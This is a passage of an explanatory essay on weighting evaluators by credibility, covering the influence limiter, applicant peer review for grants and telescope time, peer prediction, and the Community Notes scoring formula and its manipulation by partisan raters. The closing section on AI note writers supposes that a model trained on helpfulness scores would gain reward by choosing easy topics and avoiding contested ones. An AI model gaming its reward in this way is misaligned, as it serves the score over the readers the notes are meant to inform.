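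The influence limiter's bound is stronger, since the damage from each false identity stays below *c*/*n* however long the system runs. Christiano accepts a weaker bound in order to cover cases where a user rarely hears from the same source twice. In one of the preprint's examples, where people do each other favours, Christiano estimates that the proven bound would require tens of thousands of interactions per user, although real performance might be better. Christiano's bound is also too loose to discourage attackers from creating false identities, so he suggests deposits or entry fees that cover the damage a new user might do. The dissertation shows that a map of who knows whom also helps, because the damage then depends mainly on how many of the honest users' friends are dishonest. An attacker will find it harder to befriend many honest people than to open many accounts.

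Christiano assumes that honest users follow the protocol and doesn't prove that they gain by doing so. When two people interact and one has to compensate the other, each can gain by understating how much they benefited. The preprint uses the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns bargaining between a buyer and a seller with private valuations, to show that no protocol can in general give the same guarantee and also make honesty an equilibrium.

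### When tastes differ

Christiano's proof doesn't require the protected group to be honest in a moral sense. According to the dissertation, its members could simply have similar tastes. Suppose a carmaker has thousands of customers, and each car tries out new driving habits that its owners then rate. People who like gentle driving are one group, and people who like bold driving are another. The guarantee covers both groups at once, and nobody has to say which group they belong to or which style is right.

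This limit is weaker for small groups. The total loss is spread over the group's members, so the limit on each member's loss is proportional to *k*^(2/3) divided by the group's share of all users. After 8,000 interactions each, ignoring constant factors, the limit is 0.1 per interaction for a group with half the users and 0.5 for a group with a tenth of them. Payoffs only run from −1 to 1, so a guarantee of coming within 0.5 of the best result is weak.

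The influence limiter can also allow for differences in taste, because raters can have separate credit for each target. Leo's ratings might help predict what another cautious driver will like but not what Maya will like. The system would then come to use his ratings only for the other cautious driver.

### A demonstrator who praises only their own style

Suppose Ben always argues for 0.80 when a load has gaps and 0.20 when it is packed tightly, whatever the dishes look like, while the manager approves half the loads of each kind. If the prediction is 0.50 before each of his ratings, he loses an average of 9% of his credit per rating, and after 50 ratings he can expect to have less than 1% of it left. The limiter penalises only ratings that make predictions worse, so the same biased habit would earn him credit if the manager approved 80% of the loads with gaps and 20% of the tight ones.

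The choice of target is therefore crucial. Ben has no rounds in which he can favour himself freely, but only because the manager's own taste settles every trade-off, such as when one load is cleaner and another took less time. If Ben were the target, praising his own style would count as perfect accuracy. For the driving robot, Leo's honest opinions would count as errors if Maya were the target.

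Under Christiano's protocol, Ben would report a high payoff from every load with gaps and a low one from every tight load. The protocol doesn't require knowing whether he is lying or really likes gaps. In a company with many canteens, those that got poor results from following his reports would gradually stop following them, after limited losses. Ben's own canteen would go on getting loads with gaps. That seems better than what a credibility rank could offer, since nobody has to lose influence for having unusual taste. But this outcome depends on each canteen having its own robot. Maya and Leo share one car, and even a perfect prediction of what each of them would like doesn't determine whether it should pull out.

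## Grant and telescope applicants who review one another

The influence limiter needs a target who eventually reveals the right answer. Competitions for grants or telescope time have no such target, because nobody carries out the rejected projects to see whether they were better. Some organisations ask applicants to review one another, and a few have rewarded applicants whose reviews agreed with the group's by ranking their own proposals higher, rather than by giving them more influence over other people's.

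### Telescope time without a committee

The astronomer Michael Merrifield once had three weeks to assess 113 applications to the European Southern Observatory. In *Telescope time without tears*, Merrifield and Saari (2009) proposed sharing this work among all applicants.

1. Each applicant receives *m* proposals from rivals in the same subfield, apart from any that would cause a conflict of interest.
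2. They rank these in the order they think the community would choose, whatever their own preferences. Anyone who misses the deadline loses their own application.
3. The organiser gives *m* − 1 points to the first proposal on each list, *m* − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0. The totals produce a combined list. This is a version of the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method.
4. The organiser compares each applicant's ranking with the order of the same proposals in the combined list. A close match moves the applicant's own proposal up a few places, and a very poor match moves it down.

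Merrifield and Saari argue that small changes in rank do little harm, because the best proposals get time anyway, the worst don't, and choices in the middle are fairly arbitrary under any system. They simulated 100 applicants who couldn't tell apart proposals within ten places of each other. With eight reviews each, the error in the combined list was about the same size as that uncertainty. They then made 10% of the reviewers rank at random and 5% reverse their true order. The comparison in step 4 separated both groups fairly easily from the competent reviewers, although a complete reversal is the easiest kind of cheating to spot.

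The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried the scheme in 2013 on proposals about sensors. NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals* sets out the rules. Applicants formed groups of 25 to 40, and each had 30 days to review and rank seven proposals. To measure a reviewer's accuracy, NSF took the difference between each proposal's place on the reviewer's list and its place among the same seven in the combined list, and added up the differences to get *Q*. A perfect match gives 0 and a complete reversal gives 24. The bonus was

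2*a* × (24 − *Q*)/24,

where *a* is the average gap in score between neighbouring proposals. A perfect reviewer therefore moved up by about two places. In NSF's example, a reviewer with a *Q* of 18 would gain half a place.

### Four applicants and one grant

Say the canteen company will fund one of four projects, proposed by Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev. Each applicant reviews two of the others and gives one point to the better project. Everyone privately agrees on the order Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev.

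| Reviewer | Reviews | Honest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben and Carla | Ben |
| Ben | Ana and Dev | Ana |
| Carla | Ben and Dev | Ben |
| Dev | Ana and Carla | Ana |

Ana and Ben tie with two points each. If Ben chooses Dev instead of Ana, Ana drops to one point and Ben wins. Reviewers could also receive a bonus if their choice matches the order implied by the other reviewers' points. (Merrifield and Saari also suggest leaving out a reviewer's own ranking for this comparison.) Ana would earn the bonus in either case, but Ben would earn it only if he honestly chose Ana.

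| Bonus | Ben is honest (Ana, Ben) | Ben chooses Dev (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2: coin toss | 1, 2: Ben wins |
| 0.5 | 2.5, 2.5: coin toss | 1.5, 2: Ben wins |
| 1 | 3, 3: coin toss | 2, 2: coin toss |
| 1.5 | 3.5, 3.5: coin toss | 2.5, 2: Ana wins |

The bonus deters Ben from lying only if it is worth more than the point he can take from his rival. NSF's formula would set the largest bonus at exactly one point here, so he would do equally well by lying or being honest.

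The bonus also affects reviewers who have no wish to cheat. In a larger contest, Ana might compare an unusual project with a routine one, neither of which threatens her own. She has tried something similar and is 90% sure the unusual project is better, but she thinks there is only a 30% chance that the group will agree. She expects 30% of the bonus if she reports her own view and 70% if she ranks the routine project first. Whenever she thinks the group will probably disagree with her, she can expect a larger bonus by predicting the consensus. This breaks no rule, since the instructions ask for a prediction, but the funder doesn't learn which project she thinks is better.

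Merrifield and Saari call this danger "conservative mediocrity". They suggest telling all reviewers to favour exciting, speculative proposals, so that each expects the others to do the same. That might help bold proposals in general, but not when one reviewer knows something the others don't.

### Simulating the NSF pilot

In *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2013) simulated NSF's rules with 25 applicants, of whom about the top 15% would get funding. The applicant with the fifth-best proposal, just below the cut-off, reversed the true order of the seven proposals they reviewed. This raised their chance of funding by as much as 30 percentage points without the bonus, but lowered it by about 8 points with the bonus. When everyone was honest, the bonus distorted the chances of funding by up to about 4 points, because even an accurate reviewer can get an unrepresentative set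 of proposals and miss part of the bonus. Naghizadeh and Liu conclude that the benefit probably outweighs this distortion.

They don't claim that honesty is an equilibrium, and a more selective lie, like the one most of Stelmakh and colleagues' students settled on, is harder to deter. Suppose Ben's closest rival deserves first place on his list of seven, and he moves that rival to the bottom without reordering the others. His *Q* is 12, so he loses half his bonus and drops about one place. The rival loses six of a possible 42 points and drops about three and a half places if the 25 scores are evenly spread. Because the lie mainly hurts one rival, while losing the bonus sets Ben back against everyone, the lie is most tempting when a single known rival stands between him and the grant.

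The bonus fails against two applicants who help each other. In one simulation, the applicant with the eighth-best proposal reviewed a friend's, which was sixth-best, ranked it first and reversed the order of the rest of the list. This lowered the helper's own chance of funding by about 0.3 percentage points and raised the friend's by nearly 30. Someone could submit a hopeless proposal just to become a reviewer and help a friend. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest ensuring that no two applicants review each other, and having experts check the top proposals.

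In the same study, disagreement among reviewers hurt a very good proposal even when all of them were honest, because enthusiastic reviews couldn't raise it much further and hostile ones pulled it down. Disagreement helped a weaker proposal that would otherwise have had little chance. Reviewers of divisive proposals also lost part of their bonus through no fault of their own.

### What happened when observatories and funders tried it

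NSF did not release the results of its pilot, according to Physics Today's *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots*. A short news summary, *A radical change in peer review*, reports that the pilot saved time and money and that its reviews seemed comparable in quality to NSF's usual ones. These accounts don't give enough information to tell whether the bonus made anyone more honest.

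The Gemini Observatory uses applicants as reviewers for about 10% of its telescope time. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) describes a trial in which applicants' rankings correlated somewhat with the regular committee's grades, but the applicants whose proposals the committee rated highest didn't take part.

The largest body of evidence comes from ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile. Since 2021 it has required most applicants to provide a reviewer who ranks ten other proposals, and it rejects their application if they don't. It gives no bonus for agreement. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compares 80,814 of these reviews with ALMA's earlier expert panels. Two applicant reviewers ranked the same pair of proposals in the same order about 56% to 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Panel members agreed about as often before they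 met, and 63% to 71% of the time after discussion. In a 2025 survey, reviewers who saw only the written comments rated 54% of reviews as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low quality. ALMA began hiding applicants' names from reviewers when it adopted the new system, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either change.

These figures suggest that a bonus for agreement would often reward luck, since honest reviewers disagree so much. ALMA may also need such a bonus less than NSF did, because it receives about 1,600 proposals a year and a reviewer who marks down one rival hardly improves their own chances. The study can't confirm this, since it compared the overall pattern of rankings and was not designed to measure sabotage.

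The Volkswagen Foundation tried the method for grant funding alongside a conventional panel. Social Science Space's *Could distributed peer review better decide grant funding* (2025) reports that unfairly low scores for rivals did not appear to be widespread, and that a rule discarding outlying scores helped. It also mentions the alternative of splitting applicants into two pools that review each other, as in a partition rule. But Stafford's *Distributed Peer Review* notes that repeating the process would be very unlikely to produce the same winners, because so much depends on who reviews what.

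Funders are adopting the method anyway, mainly to cope with the number of applications. In September 2026, UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, announced eight measures, including wider use of applicants as reviewers for calls that attract many proposals (Salmon, 2026, *the challenges of grant assessment reform*).

### Peer prediction

An agreement bonus discourages Ana from reporting anything unusual. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, instead pays people for how much their reports help predict other people's reports. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) explains a version that uses Brier's squared error.

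Suppose inspectors report each load of dishes as "clean" or "dirty". Any one inspector sees six loads in seven as clean. The manager knows that when one inspector sees a load as clean, another sees it as clean 90% of the time, and that when one sees a load as dirty, another sees it as clean 60% of the time.

1. Ben inspects a load and reports "clean" or "dirty".
2. A program turns his report into a forecast of what another inspector will say. "Clean" becomes a 90% chance of "clean", and "dirty" becomes a 60% chance.
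3. The program picks another inspector at random, say Ana, and looks at her report.
4. It pays Ben 1 − 2 × (error)², where the error is the difference between the forecast and Ana's report, with "clean" as 1 and "dirty" as 0.

| | Ana says "clean" | Ana says "dirty" |
|---|---|---|
| Ben says "clean" | 0.98 | −0.62 |
| Ben says "dirty" | 0.68 | 0.28 |

Suppose Ben sees dirty plates and expects Ana to be honest. She will probably say "clean", so a simple bonus for matching would lead him to say it too. Under peer prediction he expects

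0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.52

for saying "dirty", but only

0.6 × 0.98 − 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.34

for saying "clean". If he sees clean plates, he expects 0.82 for saying so and 0.64 for saying "dirty". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and Ben has a reason to report the minority view when he holds it.

Always saying "clean" is also an equilibrium. If Ana does it, Ben earns 0.98 by doing the same and 0.68 by saying "dirty". Two honest inspectors earn an average of about 0.78 per load, so they would earn more by agreeing to say "clean" without looking. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because the reports don't depend on what the inspectors saw.

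Students have reached such an equilibrium under a simpler bonus for agreement. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes a class of 83 students who graded one another's homework and earned credit for matching the consensus. By the thirteenth assignment, 60% of the students were giving top marks to everything they graded. Those who still graded carefully lost credit because their accurate marks no longer matched the others'.

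### Making honesty pay the most

Kong and colleagues showed that when there are two possible reports, a designer can adjust the payments so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other. This works only if the designer knows the probabilities in step 2 and one signal is more common than the other.

When there are many similar tasks, the designer can use the reports themselves to estimate what is needed. Dasgupta and Ghosh reward two people for agreeing on a shared task, but subtract the agreement expected by chance, which they estimate from the two people's reports on other tasks. Inspectors who always say "clean" agree every time, but they would agree just as often about unrelated loads, so they earn nothing.

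*A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations* (Kamble, Marn and colleagues, 2018) proposes paying evaluators more for rarer agreements. In the canteen, two honest inspectors both say "clean" for 77% of loads and both say "dirty" for 6%. Each agreement pays 1 divided by the square root of its share, which is 1.14 for "clean" and 4.18 for "dirty". With enough tasks, no equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays much more than honesty.

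Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that these proofs assume each person has only one source of information. Students grading an essay can also see its length and formatting at a glance, and can use these to coordinate their grades. Suppose Ana and Ben agree to say "clean" for odd-numbered loads and "dirty" for even-numbered ones. The table shows their average payments, which are comparable only within a column.

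| What Ana and Ben do | Original peer prediction | Dasgupta and Ghosh | Kamble and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect and report honestly | 0.78 | 0.07 | 1.12 |
| Always say "clean" | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the load number | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.41 |

The two newer schemes deter people from always giving the same answer, but they pay more for following the load number than for honesty, and following it also saves inspectors the work of inspecting. Gao and colleagues proved that any scheme based only on reports, without advance knowledge of the relevant probabilities, has this problem in some settings.

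### Checking a few answers

Gao and colleagues suggest having somebody trustworthy, such as a teaching assistant, evaluate a few items. The designer pays people for matching the trusted report on those items and pays a fixed amount for the rest. They proved that, for every peer-prediction scheme they knew of, adding peer prediction on the unchecked items never reduces the number of checks needed and can increase it.

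For example, suppose Ben values the effort of a careful inspection at 50 cents. On a load that the manager checks, inspecting carefully earns him $5 more on average than following the load number. If he gets a fixed fee for unchecked loads, then whatever the others do, he does best to inspect once the manager checks more than one load in ten, since 0.1 × $5 is 50 cents.

Now replace the fixed fee with peer prediction. On unchecked loads, suppose it pays $2 each if everyone follows the load number, $1 each if everyone inspects, and nothing to someone who inspects alone. If the others follow the number, Ben will start to inspect only when the probability of a check, *p*, satisfies

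5*p* − 0.5 > 2(1 − *p*),

which requires checks on more than 36% of loads. Honesty becomes the better-paid arrangement for the whole group at 25%, but Ben would still have no reason to be the first to switch.

Kamble and colleagues consider spot checks impractical where opinions are subjective or true answers are hard to obtain in large numbers. A teacher who spot-checks grades also has more work as the class grows. De Alfaro and colleagues therefore arrange the students in a tree, where the teacher checks a few students, who each check a few more, and so on. They proved that accurate grading is then the equilibrium that rewards students most, and that the teacher needs to do only a small, fixed amount of work. After they added checks to their grading software, the share of students who gave everyone top marks fell by more than half.

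These schemes assume that evaluators don't care which answer wins, but rival applicants do. If marking down a competitor is worth $20 to an applicant and the organiser checks one review in ten, the penalty for a false review has to exceed $200 to deter them.

Da Silva's rule resembles the simpler of Gao and colleagues' two schemes, since it changes ranks when a result settles the matter and leaves them unchanged in trade-off rounds. If it also raised the parents' ranks whenever they agreed in those rounds, Maya and Leo could gain rank by praising every drive. An occasional check wouldn't prevent this, because no trusted evaluator can tell the couple how many minutes a crash is worth.

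## Community Notes: credibility weights in a public rating system

In the Community Notes programme on X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short notes on posts that may mislead people, and other volunteers rate the notes. X has a problem much like that of the grant funders. Nobody supplies correct answers, so X judges raters by how well their ratings match its own final verdicts.

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. By June 2025, about 1.15 million people had given 133 million ratings to 1.87 million notes, according to the data used in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). X publishes its scoring code and all the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation. New contributors have to build up a record as raters before they may write notes, so writers have usually rated other people's notes too.

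### How a note gets its score

Raters mark a note Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). A program then looks for numbers that predict these ratings as closely as possible, using the formula

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here μ is the general level of ratings, *i*ᵤ is how lenient rater *u* is, and *i*ₙ is the helpfulness of note *n*. The last two numbers place the rater and the note on a single scale of outlook. Their product is positive when the rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The program infers the scale from who agrees with whom. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford researchers and X's team, reports that the scale usually corresponds to political orientation.

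The program minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the squares of μ, *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ, but only 0.03 times the squares of the two outlook numbers. Explaining a Helpful rating by shared outlook therefore adds less penalty than explaining it by the note's quality, so *i*ₙ mainly reflects support that outlook can't explain.

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes the rules as they stood in November 2026. X recalculates everything hourly. To appear in public, a note needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 and an *f*ₙ between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose μ and every rater's leniency are 0.17, and each rater has an outlook of either +0.5 or −0.5. With the raters' numbers held fixed and very many ratings, three notes would score as follows.

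| Who rates the note | Helpfulness, *i*ₙ | Outlook, *f*ₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally, all Helpful | 0.66 | 0 | Yes |
| Both sides equally, one all Helpful and the other all Not Helpful | 0.16 | 1 | No |
| Only the +0.5 side, all Helpful | 0.29 | 0.73 | No |

The third note has no critics, but the formula attributes more than half of its support to shared outlook. This way of scoring is called bridging.

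The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. By Laprevotte's calculation, it works as if every note started with about nine ratings that pull its score towards zero, so the first note in the table would need 14 real ratings to reach 0.40. A note also needs at least four Helpful ratings from each side, according to Selvam and colleagues, and X briefly delays showing a successful note. Two weeks after someone writes a note, its status becomes permanent. Since late 2025 a second model, the Gaussian scorer, has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

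X labels notes Not Helpful if they score below −0.05. It also gives this label to some notes that it finds raters on both sides have mostly rated down. Most notes get neither a Helpful nor a Not Helpful label. In the January 2025 data that Selvam and colleagues used, 7.9% of notes were Helpful, 4.0% were Not Helpful and 88.1% still needed more ratings.

Honest rating doesn't always serve the rater under this formula. Suppose a note has 20 ratings and a score just above 0.40, and a very lenient person, with an *i*ᵤ of 0.5, likes it and rates it Helpful. The program already predicted a high rating from this person, so the new rating contributes less than the average needed to maintain the score, and the note drops to 0.398. A rating of Not Helpful would have lowered it further, to about 0.36, so the rater would have helped the note most by not rating it. Selvam and colleagues found rarer cases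 in which a rating of Not Helpful raises a note's score.

### Whose ratings count

The program scores notes in two rounds, and between them it removes people with a poor record. X's *Contributor helpfulness scores*, in the version of September 2024, sets out the tests. A person's rater helpfulness is

(*s* − 10*h*) / *t*,

where *t* is the number of their valid ratings and *s* is how many of those matched the note's final verdict. The penalty *h* counts notes they rated Helpful that other raters overwhelmingly tagged as harassment or abuse.

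A rating is valid only if the note eventually gets a verdict of Helpful or Not Helpful. The rater must also rate the note within 48 hours of its creation, and normally before it has a verdict. Otherwise people could improve their record by rating old notes whose verdict they already knew.

| What X measures | Minimum for ratings to count in the second round |
|---|---|
| Ratings made, on notes with at least five ratings | 10, and at least one valid rating |
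| Rater helpfulness | 0.66 |
| For writers: share of their notes found Helpful, minus five times the share found Not Helpful | 0.0 |
| For writers: average score of their notes | 0.05 |

Truong and colleagues found the two-thirds requirement still in the June 2025 code, and a copy of X's code from no later than August 2025 still has the penalty of 10.

This credibility rank has only two levels, since a person's ratings either count or don't. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that after the formula adjusts for outlook, it gives everyone whose ratings count equal influence on a note's quality score.

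Under the tests for writers, a person's record as a note writer affects their influence as a rater. Someone with four Helpful notes, one Not Helpful note and no others scores 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.2, and loses their influence as a rater however accurately they rate. A fifth Helpful note would raise their score to zero, which is enough to restore that influence.

X's page on helpfulness scores has no rule about rating one's own notes. A single rating can matter in a close case. With 13 Helpful ratings spread across both sides, the first note in the earlier table scores 0.39, and one more raises it to 0.40. Writers can also gain by marking down a competing note on the same post, but the tests would detect this only if the competing note later got a verdict.

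### Following a partisan rater

Suppose Rosa marks every note from her own side Helpful and every other note Not Helpful, always early enough for her ratings to be valid if the note gets a verdict. Out of 100 notes, about 8 will end up Helpful and 4 Not Helpful. If half of each group come from her side, she matches the verdict on 4 of the Helpful notes and 2 of the Not Helpful ones. Her score is 6/12 = 0.5, and X drops her ratings.

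She can pass by being choosier about what she rates.

| What Rosa does | Valid ratings | Matches | Score | Does she pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates 100 notes from both sides by outlook | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | No |
| Rates 100 notes from her own side, all Helpful | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Rates easy notes, then marks down ten good notes from the other side, which become Helpful anyway | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | Yes |
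| Does the same, but the ten notes never get a verdict | 30 | 28 | 0.93 | Yes |

In the second row Rosa is as partisan as before, but she rates only notes she is going to praise, and two thirds of the notes that get a verdict are Helpful. A single note in the harassment category would still ruin her score, which would fall to (8 − 10)/12. In the last two rows she has built up her record on easy notes that both sides agree on, such as ones about obviously fake photographs.

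The last row is the most troubling. If Rosa marks down a good note and this helps to keep it from reaching 0.40, the note gets no verdict and her rating never enters her record, though it still counts towards the note's score. Da Silva's trade-off rounds have the same gap, but Rosa can sometimes prevent a verdict by marking a note down, while Leo can't turn a checkable round into a trade-off round by criticising harshly.

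Bridging limits her influence. The program estimates her outlook and predicts that she will rate notes from the other side poorly, so it mostly attributes those low ratings to *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ. The formula handles predictable partisanship better than the helpfulness score does, but it is less effective against someone who hides their outlook most of the time.

Raters risk even less when they join a pile-on after a note has appeared. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note Not Helpful. The note had gained Helpful status about three hours after it was proposed, and it lost that status after about a day. This doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but anyone who answered the appeal ran no risk to their record, because ratings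 made after a note's first verdict are not normally valid. Researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another.

### When enough raters are dishonest

X's standard is itself based on ratings, so a large enough group of raters can shift it. Truong and colleagues tested this by running X's code on simulated data with 10,750 raters, 20,000 notes and about 1.8 million ratings. Some of the simulated raters deliberately gave low ratings to any note good enough to publish.

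When these bad raters were few, the two-thirds filter removed most of those who did much damage. It stopped working when they made up about 12% of all raters, because they had shifted the verdicts enough for their own ratings to match them. No truly helpful note then got through. In another test, the bad raters marked down only good notes from one side. At about 20% of all raters, they blocked all of these notes without affecting the other side's. When honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by outlook, as few as 5% bad raters could block nine in ten of the targeted notes.

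Twelve per cent of X's raters would be well over 100,000 people, more than an ordinary conspiracy could recruit. But manipulating a single note only requires outweighing the people who rate it. Selvam and colleagues simulated small groups of coordinated accounts that appeared to have different outlooks, and found that such a group could have pushed up to 10.7% of notes scoring below the median over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. The simulation covered only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and a bad note that becomes visible attracts new ratings that may push it back below the threshold.

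In response, X began to compare a note's overall score with its score among raters X had picked at random. If the random raters' score is much lower, X doesn't show the note. An attacker can't choose which notes X will ask its accounts to rate, so most of the false accounts never enter the random sample. This seems the most useful of the measures described here for a designer of credibility ranks, because it doesn't rely on any rater's record.

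Rules that protect notes from suppression can make it easier to promote bad ones. Laprevotte proposes publishing any note whose ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X published earlier. Adding this rule to the present system would cut the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, but it would raise the share that five accounts could promote from 4.0% to 17.7%.

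### Do raters drift towards the expected verdict?

Raters who want a good record have an incentive to predict the verdict, as they would under the agreement bonuses that funders have tried. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, looked for signs of this around September 2022, when the programme introduced a public tally called Rating Impact. It goes up when a person's ratings match the final verdict and down when they don't. New contributors need a minimum Rating Impact to write notes, and writers lose that right if at least three of their latest five notes are judged Not Helpful.

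The researchers used ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 to estimate each rater's outlook before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who stayed in the minority moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between shared outlook and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters also gave a smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes, a drop of 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

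Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, which fits the incentives, but other explanations are possible. If Rating Impact had made people fairer, their ratings would also have depended less on outlook. The programme also relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and in October 2022 it began showing notes to everyone in the United States. The retreat from controversial notes is harder to explain as fairness, but the study has no comparison group of raters unaffected by the new rule.

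Community Notes does less on controversial topics. After the change, the share of posts that received a Helpful note rose from 6.2% to 19.9% on uncontroversial topics, but only from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, together with data on political outlook in 13 countries. They blame the design. If a note needs agreement between opponents to be rated Helpful, posts about the questions that divide them will often go without one.

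Volunteers may also give up. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. Writers whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. These figures don't show how many people stop rating, but many notes soon stop receiving ratings that count. Laprevotte studied 152,749 notes that had good enough ratings but too few of them. After the first day, 44% received no further ratings from people who had earned the right to have their ratings counted.

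### From a gate to graded weights

Two groups of researchers have proposed replacing the all-or-nothing test with a weight for each rater, and they disagree about what should earn it.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable. They run the ordinary formula, measure how far each person's ratings fall from its predictions, and weight people by the inverse of their average squared error. A rater who disagrees with the majority in a consistent way keeps full influence. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this weighting reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%.

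Goyal and colleagues object to weighting raters by inverse squared error because a thorough partisan is very predictable. Suppose the formula typically misses Rosa's ratings by 0.1 and a thoughtful, less partisan colleague's by 0.3. Rosa would then get nine times as much weight as her colleague. Goyal and colleagues instead replace *i*ₙ in the formula with *ρ*ᵤ × *i*ₙ, where *ρ*ᵤ measures how strongly a person's ratings follow a note's quality once the program has allowed for outlook. A rater who responds only to outlook gets a *ρ*ᵤ near zero.

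They tested this on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US election. On heavily rated notes, their version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current formula's accuracy. It also reduced the damage from simulated attacks.

Their objection to rewarding predictability seems right, but their weights still depend on ratings alone. "Accuracy" in their test means closeness to the score a note gets once many people have rated it. Like Dawid and Skene's EM, the method can therefore reproduce a majority's mistake.

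### AI note writers

So far the ratings have only determined which notes people see, but they could also be used to train the AI systems that write notes. Since July 2025, X has let outside developers enrol AI systems as note writers. X's *Community Notes* page for developers describes how these systems can search for eligible posts and propose notes. People rate these notes in the same way as notes by human writers.

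R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined seven months of results. AI writers used 304 ratings for each note that reached Helpful status, compared with 908 for human writers. Notes from both took about six hours to get a verdict. The comparison isn't quite fair, because X at first let AI systems write only on posts where people had asked for a note. Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary.

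*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed the next step, Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. AI systems would write notes, a varied group of people would decide which to show, and the ratings would train the systems to write better ones. The helpfulness score would serve much the same function as InstructGPT's reward model. In the earlier example, the note that both sides liked would receive a reward of 0.66 and the divisive one 0.16.

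X has put part of this into practice. In its announcements, X says it now gives the best AI writers feedback from the ratings of their notes, along with access to more posts. In Collaborative Notes, an AI system drafts a note and people improve it through ratings and suggestions. Developers can learn from this feedback however they like, but supplying it is not the same as running the full training loop that Li and colleagues describe. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training a model on which papers scientists cite, not on Community Notes ratings.

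If developers train on helpfulness scores, X's tests for raters would become weights on the human feedback that trains the AI. A person who scores below 0.66 would have no say in what the model learns. Rosa, with her good record on fake photographs, would have as much say as anyone. She would also have more to gain from slanting her ratings, since each one could affect both the note in front of her and every later note the model writes.

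The gaps in the verdicts would also affect a model trained on them. A model rewarded for satisfying both sides, and able to choose which posts to write about, would get more reward by covering fake photographs and avoiding contested political claims. X already gives AI writers wider access if people who usually disagree rate their notes Helpful, which favours the same choice. A developer who also rates notes from a personal account has a reason to rate their own system's notes generously.
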